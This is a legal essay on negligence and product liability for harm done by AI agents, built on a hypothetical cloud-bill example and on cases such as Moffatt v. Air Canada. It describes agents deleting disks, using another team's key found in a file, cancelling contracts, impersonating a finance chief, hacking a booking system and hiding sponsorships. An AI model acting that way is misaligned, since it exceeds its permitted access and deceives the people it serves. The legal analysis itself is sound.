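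To judge the user, it makes more sense to treat the AI agent as the unfit borrower. The user lends it access to things such as a folder, a payment card, an email account or the company's servers.

Access isn't a movable object, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it, as some courts have already done in other situations. vLex's *Vince v. Wilson* mentions a Maryland father who was liable for funding his son's purchase of a car even though he knew his son drove irresponsibly. If paying for a car can count as supplying it, giving someone a password could plausibly count as supplying an account.

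Colorado's rule is narrower. According to vLex's *Chapter 28*, a guide to the state's law, the defendant must possess the thing or have a right to possess it, and must supply it directly. In choice 4 of the cloud-bill example, the AI agent found the other team's key in an old file, much as the one at PocketOS found its token. The user never handed over the key and had no right to it, so a negligent entrustment claim would probably fail in Colorado. The other team could still claim ordinary negligence, arguing that it was careless to let an AI agent search files that might contain working keys.

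Missouri's fourth element is easier to apply. It refers to the other person's "conduct" without requiring that person to have been negligent, so a court using it might not have to decide whether software can be negligent.

### Choosing, training and supervising

People can also be careless in how they choose or manage whoever does the work. Under section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who hires a contractor can be liable for physical harm if they didn't take reasonable care to find a competent one. The section applies to work that is dangerous unless done carefully, and to duties that the hirer owes to others. Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency is broader. Pearson's *Whodunit?* (2026) summarizes it as covering negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a human agent.

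Negligent selection is easy to apply to AI agents. Herbosch thinks that a user who picks an agent clearly unsuited to the job will generally be negligent. Negligent retention also applies, since a user can stop using an agent at any time. Yao argues that the liability of MJ Rathbun's operator depends partly on whether they ignored warning signs. Leaving the agent running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh looks like negligent retention, though that would make the operator liable only for harm done during those six days.

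Training is a poor fit because users, as Pearson notes, have little part in training a model. The closest they come is writing standing instructions, such as a project file listing the disks to leave alone.

A user might check every output, only the notable ones, or just the overall results. Herbosch regards more checking as generally more careful where it is practical. If nobody can realistically check the AI agent's work, the question becomes whether the user should have given it the job at all. Herbosch would also slightly relax the standard for people who watch over repetitive tasks, because humans are bad at paying constant attention. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

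### What courts have ruled on

People harmed by AI agents will probably have to rely on doctrines like these for now. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suing under existing law as one of the main ways to get redress while federal AI legislation moves slowly. Och writes in *Negligence AI Can Courts Keep Up* that negligence appeals to plaintiffs because it is flexible and familiar to courts, and that these cases focus more on human judgment than on AI in the abstract.

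*Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't address whether handing over a task is careless, because the case was about access to a website. Before the Ninth Circuit's ruling in August, a lower court had temporarily blocked Perplexity's tool from customers' Amazon accounts. PYMNTS reports that the lower court thought the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is closer, although it involved a chatbot rather than an agent. Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Pearson quotes one of them, Steven Schwartz, as saying he had assumed ChatGPT was a search engine. According to Yao, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by filing the fake cases and defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The ruling concerned lawyers' professional duties, so it doesn't settle what an injured stranger could claim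 from a careless user.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has published a statement on how the law applies to harm from AI. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The taskforce's statement may influence judges but doesn't bind them.

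### Five questions for a judge

Under all these doctrines, a judge must decide whether it was reasonable to give this AI agent this job, with this access and this much supervision. The table splits that into five questions and applies them to three of the cloud-bill choices, based on the situation before the agent started.

| Question | Choice 3: deleting six disks | Choice 4: switching off another team's server | Choice 6: posing as the finance chief |
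|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user know about similar failures? | Perhaps knew of reported deletions | Perhaps knew of reported misuse of keys | Probably nothing |
| What access did the user grant? | Power to delete disks | Files, one of which held a key | An email account |
| Could anyone undo the action? | Not without a backup | Yes, apart from lost work | No |
| Did the user skip a cheap safeguard? | Backing up the disks | Keeping the AI agent out of old files | Approving emails before they went out |
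| Was this the kind of harm that made delegating risky? | Yes | Arguably | Doubtful |

The case for carelessness is strongest for the disks and weakest for the email.

The last question has two parts. First, the user must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, such as a loss of data. Herbosch notes that the user need not have been able to foresee the exact event.

Second, the harm must come from the risk that made the conduct careless. If Bell's servant had dropped the gun on the boy's foot, Bell would probably have owed nothing, because the danger was that she might fire it, not that it was heavy. Similarly, skipping backups doesn't make the user liable for the AI agent's lie to a supplier. The supplier would have to show that it was careless to let the agent email outsiders unchecked. The result might then depend on whether the judge described the risk as "unauthorised messages" or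 as "impersonation", which is much harder to foresee.

### The Hand formula and the deleted disks

To decide whether a user was careless to skip a safeguard, a judge can compare its cost with the harm it might have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

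*B* < *P* × *L*

Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) counts this among the tools negligence law already has for dealing with AI.

Suppose, using invented figures for choice 3, that there is a 2% chance an unattached disk holds data the company needs, that losing the data would cost $40,000, and that a backup costs $30. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800, so it is careless to delete the disk without the $30 backup. If the same figures apply to all six disks, the expected loss is $4,800 and the backups cost $180.

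The cost of the backup is the easiest of these figures to find because cloud providers publish their storage prices. The time it takes to set up a backup may cost more than the storage, though. The loss is harder to estimate. An accountant could work out the cost of rebuilding old accounts from bank statements, but would partly have to guess what might happen if the tax authorities asked for the originals.

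The probability is the most uncertain, and the best evidence for it would be the company's own history. Suppose the company had deleted 100 unattached disks and someone later needed two of them. That gives a rate of 2%, but with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Benchmarks such as UnderSpecBench don't help, because they measure how often AI agents pick the wrong target, not how often an unused disk holds something important.

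The conclusion can still be firm when the numbers aren't:

| Chance the disk holds needed data | Cost of losing the data | Expected loss | Careless to skip a $30 backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $40,000 | $2,800 | Yes |
| 2% | $40,000 | $800 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $40,000 | $80 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | $20 | No |

With a $40,000 loss, skipping the backup would be reasonable only if the chance of that loss were below 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. The judge must use the chance as it looked beforehand, even though the old accounts were lost.

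This calculation suits someone who knows that a disk is about to be deleted, such as a user reading a permission prompt. The cloud-bill user didn't know about the disks when typing the instruction. To judge the decision to delegate, we must also multiply by the chance that the AI agent would delete the disk. At one in four, the expected loss was $200 per disk, and the user should still have arranged backups first. At one in a hundred, it was only $8. One in four seems closer, because clearing out unused storage is an ordinary way to cut a cloud bill.

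The formula also limits what a user has to do. If the burden of watching an AI agent outweighs the harm the agent is likely to cause, the user isn't negligent for failing to watch it, and an injured stranger may get no compensation from the user. Herbosch worries that this gives users too little reason to take responsibility for AI agents that are burdensome to oversee.

### Whether more care would have helped

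Even a careless user isn't liable unless taking care would have prevented the harm. A backup would almost certainly have saved the accounts. Approval prompts are less reliable, because only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command. If a user had switched off the prompts and the agent then deleted someone's data, the user could argue that they would probably have approved the deletion anyway. That argument could succeed under the usual test, which requires the injured person to show that care would more likely than not have prevented the harm.

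Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called *loss of chance*. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, a court may award the patient the full loss multiplied by the chance that the treatment would have worked. With Anthropic's figure of 0.136, someone who lost $40,000 of data would receive 0.136 × $40,000 = $5,440. This seems fairer than awarding all or nothing, but not every American court accepts the rule even for doctors. A rate measured on hired testers is also only a rough guide to what one user would have done.

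### When the user suffers the loss

The old accounts in the cloud-bill example belonged to the user's own company, so no outsider has a claim over choice 3. The user's carelessness would still matter if the company sued the deployer.

Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people who have no choice, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. The first group can decide how far to trust the agent. If they trust it too much and are harmed, their carelessness should reduce the compensation they can recover, and the better the developer informed them, the larger the reduction should be. The cyclist can't adjust to a risk they don't know about, so the case for making the people who built and used the system compensate them is stronger.

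### What ordinary users can be expected to know

Most adults know not to give a child a loaded gun, but they may have no idea whether an AI agent is safe to use with their email. Often they have only the seller's claims to go on. Jer Crane made a version of this objection when he complained about paying for airbags that didn't exist.

Pearson thinks the objection justifies a "negligence shield" for users. An injured person would have to prove that the user was at least reckless, meaning that the user thought of the danger and ignored it. Pearson argues that people have had thousands of years to get used to dogs and children, but only a few to get used to language models, which companies market as easy to use. The shield wouldn't protect users who had technical expertise in AI, had already seen the same model do something similar, or had picked a model obviously designed to be dangerous.

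Pearson writes mainly about chatbots and image generators, and relies partly on many people not knowing when they are using AI. Someone who gives an AI agent a task and their email password knows they are using AI. The shield would also protect people who ignore obvious warnings. Suppose a user clicks yes on the prompt "This will permanently delete 48 files" without reading it. The user never thought of the danger, so they weren't reckless, but any sensible person would have read the prompt. And if expertise removes the protection, users have a reason not to learn.

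Another reply to the objection is that published incidents have warned users of the risk. By August 2025, Haykel (2025) could base a discussion of AI liability on real examples of harm in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. The Replit and Gemini CLI deletions had been in the news that July.

News of one AI agent's failure is some evidence about other agents running the same model, because copies of a model tend to behave alike. One teenager's car crash, by comparison, is little evidence of how another teenager drives. The evidence about agents isn't conclusive, because their harness and permissions may differ and the developer may have since fixed the problem or replaced the model.

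The reply also assumes that users have seen the news. A programmer who uses AI agents every day has probably heard of one deleting a database, while someone planning a holiday may not have. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Few people would have expected that, so it is hard to call his first request careless. If he now asked the same agent for a place in another sold-out class without setting new limits, he would have reason to know what it might do.

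A warning in the product is better evidence that a user had notice of the risk than a news story is, because the user is more likely to see it. The warning should count for less if the seller tells users in its advertising not to worry.

### Consumers, professionals and firms

Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should depend on how well they can make an informed decision. If a developer has clearly explained a diagnostic tool's error rate, a doctor who relies on the tool should be close to strictly liable for its errors. The owner of a self-driving car can't foresee everything that might go wrong on the road, so the standard for the owner should be less demanding.

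| User | What a judge could expect them to know | What reasonable care might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer booking a holiday | Clear warnings in the product, and what they have seen the AI agent do | Setting a spending limit and reading payment prompts |
| Professional working in their own field | How to tell good work from bad in that field | Checking the work before anyone relies on it |
| Firm | Reported failures of the product, and what its own systems allow | Testing, narrow permissions, backups and a plan for when something goes wrong |

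A professional must meet the same standard with or without an AI agent. For a doctor, that means doing what a reasonably competent doctor would do. The lawyers in *Mata* knew how to look up a case and should have done so. But a lawyer who uses an AI agent for a task outside their field, such as reorganising a server, may know no more about the risks than any other consumer.

Firms can take more care than an individual user because they can divide the work among several people. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to look at how a company chose its AI vendor, tested the AI agent, monitored its outputs, kept humans involved and responded to incidents. The standard of care will also change, so letting an AI agent run with little oversight may seem reasonable now but negligent once better practices are common.

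A small firm can't afford as much testing as a bank, but it can afford a $30 backup. In the cloud-bill example, though, the person who typed the instruction may not have been able to arrange one. If the company decided which disks to back up and let staff run AI agents with permission to delete those disks, the carelessness in choice 3 may be mostly the company's.

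## What falls to the developer and the deployer

A user can take reasonable care and still lose money through a choice they didn't make. If they named the target, limited the AI agent's access and read its prompts, it is hard to see what else they should have done. Either the companies that built and supplied the agent pay for the harm, or whoever suffered it bears the loss.

### How companies shape an intermediate choice

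In choice 5 of the cloud-bill example, the AI agent cancelled a support contract, which triggered a $900 fee. The user's instruction was only one influence on that choice. The table gives invented examples of how each party could have made the choice more likely.

| Influence | Who controls it | How it could have led to choice 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Rewarded finishing the task over stopping to ask |
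| Rules on the servers that run the model | The company hosting the model | Blocked malware but not costly commitments |
| System prompt and tools | Deployer | Told the model to continue until it met the target, and let it use suppliers' websites |
| Default permissions | Deployer | Required approval to edit a file but not to end a contract |
| Instruction | User | Set a monthly target without mentioning one-off costs |

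Cheong and colleagues object to agency law's assumption of one principal and one agent. A seller can instruct an estate agent and a buyer can try to charm her, but neither can change how she thinks. A developer, by contrast, changes how a model reasons by training it, and an outsider can steer the model by planting text where it will read it.

Outsiders also have trouble telling what a company did wrong. Cheong and colleagues point out that the same harmful output could come from too little testing, a known danger the company ignored, or a restriction it imposed to prevent something worse. The company often holds the evidence that would show which of these happened. Suing everyone in the supply chain isn't a good solution, because some of them, such as a firm that sold training data, may have had almost no control over the result.

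### Whether the company authored the choice

The user never picked choice 5, which is the main objection to calling it the user's, but nobody at the developer or the deployer picked it either. If shaping a tendency were enough to make someone the author of every act that follows from it, the user would be an author too, since the user's instruction also shaped what the AI agent did.

A company can author a choice without knowing about the particular case. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. Suppose a deployer uses the system prompt to instruct an AI agent to book the sponsored hotel whenever there is one. When the agent books that hotel, the booking is the deployer's choice, even if nobody at the company has heard of the traveller. The deployer specified the type of act,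 much as a user does by approving a plan to delete temporary files.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the company would have considered it a failure if the act had not happened. The deployer would complain if its AI agent kept booking the cheaper hotel, but a developer would probably be pleased if its model never cancelled a contract without asking.

The question is harder when the developer knows how often a model does something bad. Suppose tests show that a model impersonates someone in one run in a thousand, and the developer releases it anyway. Over a million runs, the developer should expect about a thousand impersonations. It chose to release the model and should probably answer for the harm, but it didn't want any of those impersonations, and its plans didn't depend on them. The rule that foreseeing a result is only evidence of intending it should apply to companies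 as well as users.

So choice 5 may have no author. That doesn't create a responsibility gap, because a company can fairly answer for a risk it created even if it didn't choose the act.

### The excuse that the AI did it

Air Canada tried a version of this excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case about bereavement fares decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled this out.

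The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called Air Canada's attempt to treat the chatbot as separate from itself "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Rivers found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He didn't treat the airline as an employer liable for an employee's wrong. Moffatt had sued only Air Canada, so Rivers didn't have to divide the loss between the airline and any supplier of the chatbot. Small-claims rulings like this one don't bind other courts.

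California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no defendant who had used this defence successfully and gave Air Canada as an example of one that had tried. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would also exclude evidence of what actually caused the harm.

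The final text largely deals with that worry. Under the wording in force on 1 January 2026, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity".

AB 316 therefore rules out one argument but doesn't settle who pays. In a claim over choice 5, the developer could blame the deployer for not requiring confirmation, the deployer could blame the model, and both could blame the user. But they presumably couldn't assign a share of the fault to the AI agent, since it is neither a person nor a legal entity, so the people and companies involved would have to bear all of it.

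### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for harm from defective software even if they weren't careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a recent correction changed this date. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but only about a third had published draft laws by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

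DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) explains that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a deployer builds an AI agent on another company's model, the deployer makes the product and the model is a component. If a defect in the model makes the product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions, such as a badly written system prompt.

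A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how they will foreseeably use it. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules partly solve the problem that the company often holds the evidence.

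The directive's main limitation is that only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI agent destroys their holiday photos might have a claim, but PocketOS would not have had one for its database, and the cloud-bill company would have none for a $900 fee. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

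The user's fault can reduce what the company owes a victim only if the user is that victim. If an AI agent deletes a careless user's own photos, the court can reduce the user's compensation. If it deletes a neighbour's photos, the company owes the neighbour the full amount, though national law may let it recover part of that from the user.

### What a contract can settle

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms include clauses that make users responsible for an AI agent's actions. If those clauses are enforceable, the cloud-bill company would have trouble recovering the $900 from either developer, even if the product was badly designed.

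A respectable economic argument supports letting contracts allocate the risk. Gabison and Xian observe that companies selling AI agents can't anticipate everything users will do with them, so they don't want to take on a risk they can't measure. A contract can assign the risk to whichever side will bear it more cheaply. Gabison and Xian add that legislators and courts first have to clarify who would be liable without a contract.

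The argument works best when both sides understand the risk and can bargain over it. A consumer who clicks "accept" can't do either, while the deployer may have data from thousands of test runs. Gabison and Xian also describe the *least-cost avoider* principle, which places liability on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Users may be unable to spot a defect in an AI agent or change how it works, so the principle often favors holding the supplier liable. In choice 5, the deployer could have protected every customer at once by requiring confirmation before any new fee.

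Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether they would have protected the airline.

### Judging the supplier's design

American law on defective products often asks whether the maker could have used a safer design. Yao proposes a way to answer this for AI agents, called the *Reasonable Agent* standard. A company would meet it by building in four things:

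- *Verification gates.* The AI agent describes any high-risk action, including a large financial commitment, and gets the user's confirmation before taking it.
- *Epistemic transparency.* When someone may rely on the AI agent's advice, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- *Runtime grounding.* During long tasks, the system checks that the AI agent is still pursuing what the user asked for, for example by limiting the number of tool calls or renewing its permissions.
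- *Forensic logging.* The company keeps records of prompts, tool calls and approvals in a form that reveals tampering.

Yao notes that Claude Code and Codex already have gates for technical risks, such as running commands or reaching the network, but whether they also stop at legally important boundaries remains an open question. A harness might require approval for every shell command and still let the agent cancel a contract as freely as it loads a web page.

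Yao sees the standard's main advantage as that a court can apply it without expertise in machine learning. It is much easier for a judge to check whether a product prompts the user before spending money than whether a model's output was reasonable.

But a gate may not protect anyone. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation prompts, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment let the dangerous command through. If the standard requires only that a gate exist, a company can meet it with prompts that hardly anyone reads. The user's click then becomes evidence against the user, who would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

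A court could ask how often people catch dangerous actions at that gate. This seems the better test, and deployers can run the experiments. But it gives up part of the advantage Yao claims, because the judge would have to weigh test results, not just check for a feature. Yao's gates would probably work better than Anthropic's prompts if the gates appeared only for a few serious actions, but Yao says this still needs to be tested experimentally.

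### Shifting liability as autonomy rises

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, would divide liability between the user and the developer according to how much the AI agent decides for itself. It sorts AI agents into five levels based on the range of tasks they perform, who decides when and how they act, and what they can reach. At levels 1 and 2, an AI agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it decides and acts with very little human involvement, and most of the liability falls on the developer, a term that here includes everyone who builds the product. The brief is less clear about level 3, which it groups with the higher levels in one place and the lower ones in another.

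The model is British law on automated vehicles. According to Interface, the person in charge of a self-driving car isn't criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. Under a separate Act on civil claims, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Interface argues that attaching more liability to higher levels of autonomy would encourage companies to build better controls. If level 5 carries more liability than level 4, a developer has a reason to sell a level 4 product that asks before it spends money.

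The main objection, which Interface raises itself, is that users would have less reason to be careful. A user who expects the developer to pay might give a highly autonomous AI agent a job it is plainly unfit for. Interface replies that users should still have a duty to choose and oversee AI agents with care.

The comparison with cars also has a weakness. Britain requires a regulator to authorise a self-driving car before anyone uses it on the road, so the person inside has some official assurance that it is safe. AI agents have no comparable approval. A coding agent's level also depends on its settings, which the user often picks. If liability depended only on the level, users could reduce their share by turning off the prompts.

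It would be better to divide the loss according to who chose to let the agent operate unsupervised. The deployer should bear more of it if unsupervised operation is the default, and the user should bear more if they turned it on after a clear warning. Yao would also want the user's waiver to be specific and proportionate to the risk.

### Who pays the $900

Suppose the cloud-bill company needs its support contract and signs up again the next day at the old price. The supplier won't waive the $900 fee, so the company has lost exactly that amount. It claims the money from the deployer and the developer, and a court divides the fault among the company, the deployer and the developer. This example leaves out the terms of service and the rules that restrict claims for purely financial loss.

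In the first case, the product had no confirmation step for fees, and the user didn't know that the contract had an exit fee. In the second, the product had a confirmation step for all fees, but the user had turned it off after a warning that the AI agent might cancel contracts at a cost. The user also knew about the exit fee. The percentages are illustrative.

| Facts | User | Deployer | Developer |
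|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation step, fee unknown to the user | 10% ($90) | 70% ($630) | 20% ($180) |
| Confirmation turned off after a warning, fee known to the user | 80% ($720) | 15% ($135) | 5% ($45) |

In the first case, the user bears a small share of the responsibility because they set a monthly target and gave the AI agent access to suppliers without mentioning one-off costs. The deployer bears the largest share because it controlled the harness and could easily have added a confirmation step. The developer's share reflects the model's tendency to go ahead without asking, which varies widely between models. If one company is both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is for Claude Code, it would bear both shares, which total 90%.

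In the second case, the user still didn't choose the cancellation, but they knowingly gave up a safeguard against it. The suppliers keep a small share of the responsibility because the AI agent could have left the contract alone and reported that it missed the target.

The two cases differ in two facts, and changing one at a time shows which matters more. If the product had no confirmation step but the user knew about the fee, the user's share might rise from 10% to 25%, because knowing about a fee is little help to someone who doesn't expect the AI agent to cancel the contract. If the user had turned off the confirmation step without knowing about the fee, their share might rise to 65%.

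The shares of fault therefore depend most on whether the product gave the user a real chance to stop the cancellation and the user knowingly gave it up. In many American states, a claimant who is more than half at fault recovers nothing, so turning off that one safeguard could reduce the company's recovery from $810 to zero.
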